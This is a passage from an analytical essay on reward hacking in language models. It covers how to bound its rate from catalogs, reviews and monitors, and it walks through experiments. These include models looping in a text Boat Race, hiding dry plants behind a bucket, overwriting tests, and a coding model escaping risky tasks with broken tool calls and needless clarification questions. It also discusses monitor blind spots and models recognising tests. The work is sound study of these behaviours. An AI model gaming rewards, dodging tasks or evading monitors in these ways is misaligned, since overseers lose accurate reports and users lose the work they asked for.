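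Suppose all twenty occurrences happened at one company, which has a 20% chance of being willing to publish such things and an 80% chance of publishing none of them. Any one occurrence still reaches a catalog with probability 0.027, as before. But if the company is willing to publish, each occurrence has a chance of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, and if it isn't, none of them has any. So

*P*(no entry) = 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.135)²⁰ ≈ 0.81.

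The undecided person's 50% now falls only to 45%. More occurrences would barely lower it further, because the chance of an empty catalog never drops below 80%. A million loops at this company would still leave it at 44%.

The evidence weakens even more in the more favorable case, where twenty independent occurrences made the empty catalog nearly conclusive. If a single decision with a 50% chance of disclosure covers all twenty, the catalog stays empty at least half the time, and the undecided person ends up at 33% instead of 1%.

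| Invented case, 20 occurrences | Chance of no entry | An even prior falls to |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.027, independent | 58% | 37% |
| *q* = 0.027, five companies with four cases each | 63% | 39% |
| *q* = 0.027, one company | 81% | 45% |
| *q* = 0.2, independent | 1% | 1% |
| *q* = 0.2, one company | 50% | 33% |

If five companies decide separately whether to publish, the result is close to the independent case. The number of separate decisions to publish matters more than the number of runs. The classical record is fairly strong in this respect, since the Lehman collection alone drew on more than 50 researchers in many groups. But only a handful of companies train the most capable language models.

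Cases can share factors other than secrecy. For a given average *q*, any factor that raises or lowers the chances of many occurrences being recorded at once makes an empty record more likely. Examples are a blind spot in a widely used monitor and a cataloger who reads only papers about coding agents.

A company's silence can also depend on what it would like to say. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* describes a source that wants its audience to believe something but is constrained by, for example, the need to be accurate. If such a source stays silent, the paper argues, the audience may infer that it doesn't believe what it would like to say. A developer would presumably like to announce that it had searched its training runs for reward loops and found none. No such announcement has appeared, which is slight evidence that developers haven't searched or didn't like what they found. I think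 the evidence is only slight because developers publish few negative results about anything.

### No finds in a reviewed sample

Reviewed transcripts support a claim of absence much better than a catalog does, because the reviewer knows how many runs were examined. Let *n* be the number of runs reviewed, *r* the share of all such runs that contain the pattern, and *s* the sensitivity of the review. The review then finds the pattern in any given run with probability *rs*, and finds it in none of them with probability (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

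The largest rate that fits with finding nothing, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05. For small rates the solution is

*r* ≈ −ln(0.05) / (*sn*) ≈ 3 / (*sn*).

Suppose a review with 85% sensitivity covers 1,000 runs and finds no reward loops. The true rate could still be as high as 3 / 850, or 0.35%, which is about 88 loops in a training step of 25,000 runs. If the sensitivity were 20%, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 375 loops per step.

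Only runs that offered the exploit should count toward *n*. If only 50 of the 1,000 runs had a reward that the model could collect twice, the upper bound on how often models do so when they can is about 7%. If none did, the review provides no evidence about that rate, however many transcripts it covered. METR's HCAST runs are close to this second case for reward loops, because no score there could exceed 1.

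The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a model tends to treat each task the same way every time, a thousand runs on ten tasks are closer to ten observations than to a thousand. For example, o3 eventually cheated in every run of one METR task, so an evaluator who left that task out would have missed all of those cases.

The least reliable number in the formula is usually the sensitivity, *s*. METR reported 80% to 90% sensitivity for the best monitors, but measured it on the kinds of cheating in its own dataset. Measuring a monitor's sensitivity to reward loops in language-model transcripts requires some transcripts that contain them. One way to get these is to instruct a model to loop, then mix those runs in with the others and count how many of them the reviewers find. Planted cases may be more obvious than natural ones, though, so the test could overestimate the reviewers'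 sensitivity.

### Two detectors and the cases both missed

When two detectors have searched the same runs, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much they missed. Ecologists count animals the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many turn up in a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably took about half of all the fish.

METR unintentionally provided the numbers for such an estimate when it compared its two search methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The monitor found four of the five known cases and the search for high scores found three, so two cases turned up in both searches.

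The score search gives a test of the monitor. Of the three cases it found, the monitor had caught two, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds. If the monitor's four cases are two thirds of the total, the total is six. In general, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is

*T* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 4 × 3 / 2 = 6,

where *T* is the total number of cases, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two detectors found, and *m* is the number that both found. The estimate tends to be off in small samples, so Chapman proposed a corrected version:

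*T* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 5 × 4 / 3 − 1 ≈ 5.7.

Taken at face value, then, METR's two methods together missed about one case, or possibly none.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases is too uncertain to take at face value. If the monitor had missed one of the two shared cases, the estimate would have been 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. The monitor's sensitivity of two thirds is based on only three cases, and the exact 95% interval for two successes in three runs from about 9% to 99%. If the sensitivity were 9%, the monitor's four finds would imply more than 40 cases in total.

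A larger sample would fix that problem, but it would not fix the method's assumption that a case's chance of being caught by one detector is unrelated to its chance of being caught by the other. Real exploits differ in how conspicuous they are. A successful cheat that the model describes in its comments is easy for both detectors to catch, while a failed attempt that goes unmentioned is hard for both. If METR's runs also contained ten unmentioned failures that neither detector could catch, both formulas would still give about six, because neither formula uses any information about such cases.

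METR found some evidence of such cases in its full reading of o3's runs, which included many failed attempts that the score search had missed. METR took the disagreement between its detectors as a sign that its totals could be significant underestimates, a stronger warning than one missing case out of six would suggest.

Public health researchers have the same problem when they count patients from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also notify the other register, so a case in one is more likely to be in the other and the estimate is too low. The review strongly recommends at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent requires a third. Software engineers have tried the method with people who inspect documents for defects. *Quantitative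 evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the models substantially underestimated the number of defects and that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, whereas METR had two detectors.

*Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* used Chao's lower bound alongside Chapman's formula because dependence between the sources affects Chao's less. With two detectors, Chao's formula adds (cases found once)² / (4 × cases found twice) to the number of known cases. For METR's runs, this gives 5 + 3² / (4 × 2), or about 6.1. This estimate is a minimum, and it excludes cases that no detector could have found.

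The practical solution is to add a third detector that fails for different reasons, such as reading a random sample of the runs that neither method flagged. A random sample is as likely to include an inconspicuous case as a conspicuous one. Reading these runs is slow because most of them will be clean.

### Kinds of exploit that nobody has seen

METR's five cases could all belong to one pattern, and so could any that it missed. Anyone asking about missing patterns needs to know how much of the gaming belongs to kinds that haven't turned up yet. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Draw *n* cases of gaming independently from the same source and sort them by pattern. Let *f*₁ be the number of patterns that appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next case belongs to a pattern not yet seen is

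*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

This works because each case can be treated as if it had come last. For *f*₁ of the *n* cases, the pattern appears in none of the others, so it would have been new.

In an invented example, a team confirms 200 cases of gaming in randomly chosen runs: 150 edited tests, 42 leaked answers, and eight patterns that appear once each. The estimate is 8 / 200, so all unseen patterns together should account for about 4% of future cases. If the team has seen no reward loops, loops might make up most of that 4% or none of it, but they are unlikely to be much more than 4% of the gaming in those runs.

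Even that estimate needs a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to rare facts in training data, cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*n*) of the truth. With *n* = 200 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 36 percentage points, too wide to be useful for an estimate of 4%. With 10,000 cases, it is about 5 points. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of patterns, so typical errors are considerably smaller.

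The formula doesn't work on a catalog. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) explains why in the case of software bugs. It uses the same fraction to estimate how likely a user is to hit a bug that testers never reported. The estimate depends on how often each bug was encountered, so it works if every encounter is recorded, for instance through automatic crash reports. It doesn't work for a curated list with one entry per bug, or for public bug archives, where most bugs get a single report no matter how many people they affect.

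The estimate is unreliable for Krakovna's spreadsheet. If each of the 62 rows counts as its own kind, *f*₁ / *n* is 62 / 62, implying that the next case of gaming is certain to be a new kind. Grouping the rows by mechanism would lower the figure, but it still wouldn't be meaningful, because the size of each group depends on which stories people sent in. The estimate rises when a cataloger prefers novelties and falls when lists copy from one another, as several did with the Q\*bert bug.

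Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas add that an archive covering many releases mixes several populations, so its coverage never stabilizes. A catalog of language-model exploits is similarly mixed because it covers many models, each with its own training.

A proper random sample has limits too. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cautions that its own estimates of this type cover what its sampling process has yet to draw, not what another process might find. If a team samples only coding tasks with one pass-or-fail reward at the end, the next ten thousand runs won't contain a reward loop either. The estimate for new patterns could correctly fall almost to zero without implying anything about settings that reward each lap.

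The standard margins for Good–Turing hold only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a tester who keeps sampling until the estimate seems low enough will stop too early too often. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that a tester can check after every run and still trust when deciding to stop. They tried it on real coding sessions, in which a language model had identified failures and clustering had sorted them into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. Showing that this share had fallen below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average, even with every label taken as correct.

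That much testing for a modest reduction suggests a long tail of rare failures. These included all sorts of failures, not just gaming, and testers would have stopped finding new categories sooner if the categories had been coarser.

Li and colleagues also let a cheap, fallible labeler do most of the labeling, provided that every real failure has some chance of being checked against a correct label. With random checks, one version of the method needed only 896 correct labels, though it went through almost 9,000 sessions. The guarantee is lost without that condition, because a labeler that always misses one kind of failure will make the system look finished when it isn't. A monitor that has never seen an example of a reward loop may always miss reward loops.

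### An absence claim with its terms stated

OpenAI has made one claim of absence that meets most of these requirements. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tried to predict, before release, how a new model would behave in ChatGPT. They chose user messages at random from real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, while other graders measured the rates of known kinds. After release, the researchers took the same measurements on the new model's real traffic.

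A model may behave well because it recognizes a test. None of the formulas above can account for this, but the design addresses it. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and about 99% or more of traditional evaluations as tests. An exploit that doesn't appear in a recognizable test may still appear in use.

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, the team registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior occurred in ChatGPT traffic at or above a set rate. It calculated that rate for a sample of about 700,000 conversations, assuming that its audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. The calculation allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% risk of missing any of them.

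Ten kinds with a total risk of 5% leave 0.5% for each. So the threshold θ is the lowest rate at which a behavior would turn up fewer than ten times in the sample with a probability of at most 0.5%. A behavior expected 20 times just meets this condition, which gives

θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%,

or about one reply in 35,000. The simpler bound for zero finds, with perfect sensitivity, would have been 3 / 700,000, almost seven times lower. The team gave up that precision because it didn't assume that an audit can spot a new behavior from one example, and because it was looking for several possible behaviors instead of one.

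The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind, so Williams and colleagues could conclude at the 5% level, given the assumptions, that none occurred at or above the threshold.

The team filed the first version of the registration on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and an amended version on April 20, after it. The amendment changed the forecasts of known behaviors but not the hypotheses, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. Under the same registration, the team also had to report that its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each known behavior would stay at the previous model's rate.

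The argument depends most on the assumption that the audit always catches anything that appears ten times. That is a strong claim with little evidence behind it. The audit would have caught calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking new in GPT-5.1, if OpenAI had run it on a simulation before that release, but Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence from a single, fairly common behavior. If the audit had a blind spot, a larger sample wouldn't help, for the same reason that more occurrences didn't help with the secretive company.

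Simulation alone would have supported a weaker claim than the real traffic did. One known behavior occurred in 1.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies but 35.2 of every 100,000 real ones. A new behavior that the simulation suppressed to the same degree would be about 21 times harder to find before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure, and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. Even a behavior just under the absence test's threshold could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

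The sample's exclusions matter most for interpreting the missing classical patterns. The sample left out business and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most known gaming by language models happens in coding-agent work. An ordinary chat rarely has a score, let alone one that rises each time the model repeats a step, so the study had little chance of catching a reward loop.

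Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions in another part of the study, but registered no absence hypothesis for them. Under the same rules, that many sessions would support a threshold of about 0.017%, or one in 6,000. Such a result would be useful for reward loops if someone first counted how many of the sessions offered a reward worth collecting repeatedly.

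## Giving language models the classical tasks

Instead of searching existing transcripts for a reward worth collecting twice, an experimenter can build a task that offers one. Suppose a language model gets a task that older agents gamed, and the experimenter records every run and publishes the totals. Then nothing depends on who happened to look or what a company was willing to release, and any remaining difference between the old agents and the model is a difference in behavior. (An experimenter can still leave a dull result in a drawer, of course.)

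DeepMind had already built suitable tasks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In each world, the agent is trained on an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted.

Boat Race is a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. Entering an arrow square clockwise adds 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. A clockwise lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping clockwise onto an arrow square and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, or 4 points in eight steps, the same as a lap. The hidden score is clockwise movement minus counterclockwise movement, so moving back and forth scores about zero.

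In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward depends on how many plants look watered. One square holds a bucket. An agent that steps there has the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, even the dry ones.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard game-playing algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on these worlds. Both learned to move back and forth on the boat track and to use the bucket. The team trained each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce noise, so even this classical result covers only the more successful agents.

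### The text versions

Çağatan and Zhao turned all nine worlds into text and gave them to four language models that had no training on the tasks. They ran 100 episodes from five random seeds and stopped each episode after 50 steps, half the original limit. The prompts included the grid as typed characters, the model's own symbol, the four possible moves and the model's last four steps. They left out the goal, the rewards and anything about safety, partly because the models might have learned the right answers from text about the Gridworlds in their training data.

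The table shows the average scores in the two worlds most relevant to the missing patterns. The arrow count is calculated from the observed reward. A model loses 50 points over fifty steps, so one that enters *k* arrow squares clockwise earns 3*k* − 50.

| Model | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Paid arrow entries | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
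| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 | 10 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 | 20 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 | 10 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 | 25 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao list about 50 as the maximum observed reward in Boat Race, but that figure applies to the original 100-step episodes. A model can earn at most 25 in 50 steps, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned nearly the maximum.

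### Gaming or incompetence

Çağatan and Zhao present GPT-5-mini's behavior in Boat Race as reward hacking. In the episode they illustrate, the model starts stepping on and off one arrow square after step 36, writes that it has been oscillating, and continues. But stepping on and off the square perfectly would have earned 25 points, the same as perfect laps. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43, well below the model that went around the track.

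GPT-5-mini's hidden score doesn't fit a pure loop either. If each clockwise step counts as one point, as Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score of 48.42 in 50 steps suggests, then GPT-5-mini's 12.66 is about a lap and a half of net progress. GPT-5-mini also had no reward to guide it, since the printed prompts don't show one and no training had connected the arrows with one. Oscillation under those conditions may just reflect uncertainty about the next move.

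GPT-5-mini's hidden score was two thirds higher at the high effort setting than at the default (21.2 versus 12.66), so more reasoning seems to have helped. We would expect this if the problem were partly a lack of skill. Çağatan and Zhao, however, call the two scores comparable and conclude that the loop is a stable tendency.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the missing instructions explained the model's behavior, by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82, but it still completed fewer than half as many laps as Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without being told the objective. They describe the original behavior as a clear exploit, though it is hard to see why, since both its scores were negative and it was drifting backward around the track. The ablation mostly shows that Qwen3-235B-Instruct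 is bad at Boat Race and improves when told the goal. Running it on GPT-5-mini, the model that looped, would have been more informative.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses another version of the game that comes closer to a fair test. The prompt states the reward per arrow and the penalty per step, and tells the model to maximize its reward over 20 steps, so a loop would at least be a response to a stated objective. But loops and laps still earn the same reward, so choosing laps would not show restraint. Removing two of the arrows would make a model choose between the score and the race, because a lap would then lose 2 points (2 × 3 − 8) while eight steps of looping would still earn 4. The CoastRunners boat was in roughly that position, since its loop scored higher than human players did.

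A gap between observed reward and hidden score can also be misleading. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. GPT-5-mini's observed reward exceeded its hidden score by 14.70, almost exactly the 15-point gap expected from a model that always takes the shortcut. So it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas an agent that games supervision would avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was present.

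Good scores can also be accidental. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score of 41.27. Its transcripts show that it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Tomato Watering is the stronger case. Its observed reward and hidden score can differ only when a model uses the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's scores were identical in every seed, so it apparently never did. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was almost four times its hidden score and more than twice Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward, although it kept fewer plants watered. Unlike the loop in Boat Race, the bucket earned more observed reward than doing the task as intended, and three of the four models used it.

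The models may not have understood what they were doing. A model standing in the bucket square sees a fully watered garden and could reasonably conclude that it has finished. Leike and colleagues raised the same difficulty for their own agents, which could not have known that the bucket didn't really water the garden. The result shows that language models will take this exploit when it is available, but it is weak evidence that they were seeking the reward.

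### Training on the classical reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds, including Boat Race but not Tomato Watering. The prompt still didn't mention a reward, but the models were now trained on the total reward from each run, much as the CoastRunners agent had been trained on the game's score.

Before training, the four models were poor at Boat Race, with observed rewards between −24 and −36. Afterward, models of every size went back and forth on a single arrow square. The 7B and 14B models reached about 22 points, or 24 paid arrow entries out of a possible 25, with hidden scores near zero. (The 14B runs stopped before they had fully converged, because the budget ran out.)

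This is a reward loop in a language model, and training produced it in the same way as the classical loops. It shows that language models can learn reward loops, and is much better evidence of this than GPT-5-mini's wandering. The absence of reward loops from the language-model record must therefore have another explanation.

Çağatan and Zhao explain the loop as a failure of exploration. The model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it quickly finds a behavior that gets reward. Training strengthens that behavior before the model has tried anything else. They tested several remedies, mostly in Absent Supervisor. Giving credit step by step made no difference, and neither did showing the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration worked until the model found the shortcut and settled on it.

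Boat Race demonstrates this lock-in poorly because a model that earns 22 points from looping could gain at most 3 more by switching to perfect laps. Even a model that explored thoroughly would have had little incentive to change.

Island Navigation is a better task because its observed reward matches what the designers wanted. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, while stepping into the water ends the episode. The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models kept walking into the water. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook the water for the goal, and that training then favored walking into it because a quick death takes fewer steps than a long, unsuccessful search. One of the three 14B runs learned to reach the goal.

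The untrained 14B model had averaged −2.10, so at a loss of one point per step, it was in the water after about two steps. The habit of entering the water early therefore predated training, which usually failed to break it, forgoing more than 40 points per episode. The outcome resembles that of the classical agents that ended an episode to avoid further losses, although here the behavior seems to have begun as a mistake about the map.

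### Exploits that models don't find

Lock-in could also keep models away from exploits. A language model mostly tries actions that look sensible, so one that can solve a task honestly from the start earns reward for doing so and may never try the exploit. The classical agents, A2C and Rainbow, began with more or less random moves, which eventually take an agent back and forth across an arrow.

*Countdown-Code* provides good evidence for this. Its task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so cheating is easy and earns full reward every time. Reinforcement learning alone taught only two of eight models to cheat, while the other six improved at the arithmetic.

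The researchers then fine-tuned the honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. This time, after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated, so exposure to examples of cheating isn't always enough to produce it.

Exposure to examples may also influence which exploit a model uses. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always overwrote the test, which was one of the tricks in o4-mini's examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any examples, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. These are only two models, and they differ in size. But if the effect is general, test tampering could be common in the language-model record partly because models keep learning it from text that other models wrote.

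In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open research group EleutherAI tried to observe reward hacking emerge during training, chiefly in Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and included hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. Across many variations, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were buggy attempts at real solutions that passed because the tests were weak.

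EleutherAI next fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Since the two models were about equally able to find exploits when asked, this gap came from how often they looked for them unprompted.

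Other model families hack more readily than Qwen 3. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a LessWrong post, summarizes work by Sid Black and colleagues, who got consistent reward hacking from Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models on competition programming problems. An experimenter who tested only Qwen 3 could have accurately reported no hacking in those models, but the finding would not have held for language models in general.

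A developer can also make an exploit really absent by blocking it during training. Song and colleagues had disabled the two commands that display a project's history, then restored them for a test on 500 software bugs. The share of bugs that the agent fixed fell from 61.4% to 58.4%, even though access to the history should have made the test easier. For an earlier version of the agent, without reinforcement learning, the share fell from 57.8% to 57.0%.

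Song and colleagues suggest that the agent was bad at the exploit because it had never practiced it. Their counts of attempts partly support this. The earlier version tried to use the history in 51 cases and the final agent in 28, and each fixed about 57% of the bugs in those cases, no better than usual.

A fall of three points is only 15 bugs, though, which could be chance. Success could also be low because most of those projects' histories contained no later fix to copy. It is safer to conclude that the final agent tried the exploit in about 6% of cases, with no obvious benefit. An audit that looked only for undeserved successes would have found little, even though the agent still sometimes tried the exploit.

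### Eight settings, five without code

Most of these experiments involve grids or code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with a suite of eight settings. Three involve coding, by their count, including the data-entry exercise in which Claude invented a summary. The other five don't:

- In customer service, the model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. It can game its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer is angry.
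- In sales, the model is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.
- As an email assistant, the model can tell its user to ignore a message that recommends a better email assistant.
- In one multiple-choice setting, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.
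- In another, the model chooses between a bad action with a high reward and a good action without one.

Every frontier model gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Average rates were highest for the easier coding problems, the known wrong answer and the sales quota. So language models will game objectives unrelated to software, though developers' reports about training hardly mention this. That is decent evidence that the reports cover a narrower range of gaming than the models show.

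Two of the settings also address the problem that spoiled Boat Race. A customer-service model might omit the rating link because it is careless, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues subtract the omission rate for friendly customers from the rate for angry ones. For the email assistant, the control message recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. A merely incompetent model should do about equally badly in both conditions. But they set negative differences to zero, so random variation can make an unbiased model appear slightly biased.

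None of the settings tests the classical patterns directly. The sales quota comes closest to a repeating reward, but it gives the reward only once, when the total is high enough, so a model has no reason to keep going. No setting lets a model quit to stop a mounting loss, and none has a physics simulator to exploit. The suite shows that models game a wider variety of objectives than the public record suggests, but not whether they would repeat the same actions to keep collecting points.

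The rates also depend heavily on how the task is worded. When the data-entry prompt told models to skip tasks they couldn't solve, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which dropped to 7%. Explicitly forbidding invalid sales brought gaming in the sales setting close to zero. The same model could therefore have a quite different rate under another developer's prompts.

### From built tasks to production training

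Researchers often have to elicit a behavior in order to study it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for instance, trained a model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. It described the available hacks in the system prompt, as an earlier Anthropic experiment had done. This is a sensible way to study the effects of reward hacking, but the model does not have to find the exploits itself, so the resulting rate of hacking is weak evidence of how often models discover such exploits unaided.

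Small experiments have the opposite problem, because they may end before a model finds an exploit. Suppose a model tries some exploit once in a million runs. In 25,000 runs, which is one training step at Xiaomi's scale, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 2.5%. After 100 such steps, the chance is about 92%, and once the exploit has earned a reward, training can make it common. *SimHack* (2026) describes reinforcement learning amplifying initially rare hacks in this way, and reports that the same starting model can develop very differently under different training procedures. EleutherAI's failure to produce much hacking is therefore limited evidence about what happens when a company trains for far longer.

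Outsiders also can't check which exploits a finished model practiced during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, had no access to the training runs of the frontier models they tested. In rare cases, a model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, but a model can register that possibility without mentioning it.

Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. The trained Qwen2.5 models revealed one such problem, which is that a repeating reward can make a language model loop. How often this happens in production depends on how many production tasks repeatedly reward the same step. Gridworld experiments can't measure that number, and developers haven't published it.

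## The missing patterns checked one by one

Small language models trained on a text version of Boat Race learned to loop, so at least one missing pattern can return when an experimenter sets up the conditions for it. The sequel to the Lehman collection is an obvious place to check whether the patterns also appear in work that nobody designed to produce them. In that sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Krakovna, present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. They conclude that large models trained on internet data still game their objectives, sometimes more than older systems did. But they picked the anecdotes, as the Lehman team had, so although the collection can show that a pattern has returned, a pattern's absence from it doesn't show that the pattern has disappeared.

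A pattern has recurred if, in at least one case, a language model exploited the same flaw in the objective in the same way. It is probably absent if the exploit was available in many runs and somebody looked for it with a method that would have found it, but found nothing. A pattern that meets neither condition is untested.

### Declining to play

In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games by looking for button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory. It had picked those numbers by analyzing a recording of human play. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before losing and left it paused. Pausing kept the numbers from falling, as they would have after a loss, and the objective did not penalize waiting. Anyone watching could catch this, because the game had visibly stopped.

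A language model can avoid a loss this way only if failure costs it something and some way out costs less. Much of the training that developers have described doesn't meet this condition. If a failed run and an abandoned run both earn 0, quitting gains nothing. Suppose instead that success earns 1, failure costs *b*, and the way out earns 0. A model with probability *p* of succeeding can expect *p* − *b*(1 − *p*) from trying, which is negative whenever

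*p* < *b* / (1 + *b*).

With *b* = 1, the model does better to get out of any task that it has less than an even chance of completing.

Cursor created these conditions when it trained its coding model, Composer, on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model on billions of tokens of these interactions, then tests and releases the new version. Composer learned two ways to avoid tasks that it might fail.

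One involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to emit a broken call when it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues don't explain why training strengthened this habit, even though a discarded example can't earn a reward. A plausible explanation is that each failure with a valid call made valid calls less likely on that kind of task, and broken calls gained some of the lost probability because the probabilities of a model's options add up to 1. Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples, but it doesn't say in its account how anyone noticed the problem.

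Composer also put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor didn't want to eliminate this behavior, since a question is often the right response to a vague request. But the reward never penalized questions, however rarely Composer edited, and without a correction the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, but hasn't published the new formula. In the simple model above, with *b* = 1, a penalty of 0.5 for asking a question would lower the break-even point from one half to one quarter.

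Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in real use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users who want something done will object and report each hack as a bug. That seems right for broken tool calls but is less convincing for the questions, because a user who gets a sensible question has little to complain about, and a monitor reading the transcript would probably let it pass too. The problem was visible in the trend over many sessions, and only to someone tracking edits.

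Both exploits match the paused game, so this pattern has recurred. In each case, the objective penalized losing but not opting out, and the system opted out. The match holds whether or not Composer broke its calls "deliberately", as Cursor puts it. The two stories were probably easier to publish than usual because they support Cursor's case for training on real use. A company without such a case might have fixed the reward and published nothing.

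Other signs of the pattern are harder to classify. Williams and colleagues tracked "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. It occurred in 45.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 17.6 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. The behavior looks like Composer's, but Williams and colleagues don't identify a reward that would have encouraged it, so it could equally be excessive caution.

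Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses a similar loophole. Some developers drop runs that exceed the maximum length, which would let a failing model escape a penalty by writing past the limit. Cursor tried dropping them at small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in training. It cites earlier work in which dropping such runs made outputs grow too quickly. That growth would fit loss avoidance, but outputs could also have grown on all tasks because excess length was no longer penalized. Checking whether they grew most on tasks the model usually failed would help distinguish the two explanations.

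### Rewards for activity along the way

The CoastRunners boat could collect the same reward repeatedly. In the coding runs that developers have described in most detail, the reward comes once, at the end. In research on mathematical reasoning, some training methods offer more chances to collect reward because they use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution.

*Stop Summation* (2025) describes how this can go wrong. If step *i* earns *r*ᵢ, a common approach credits step *t* with its own reward and all the later ones:

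*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ.

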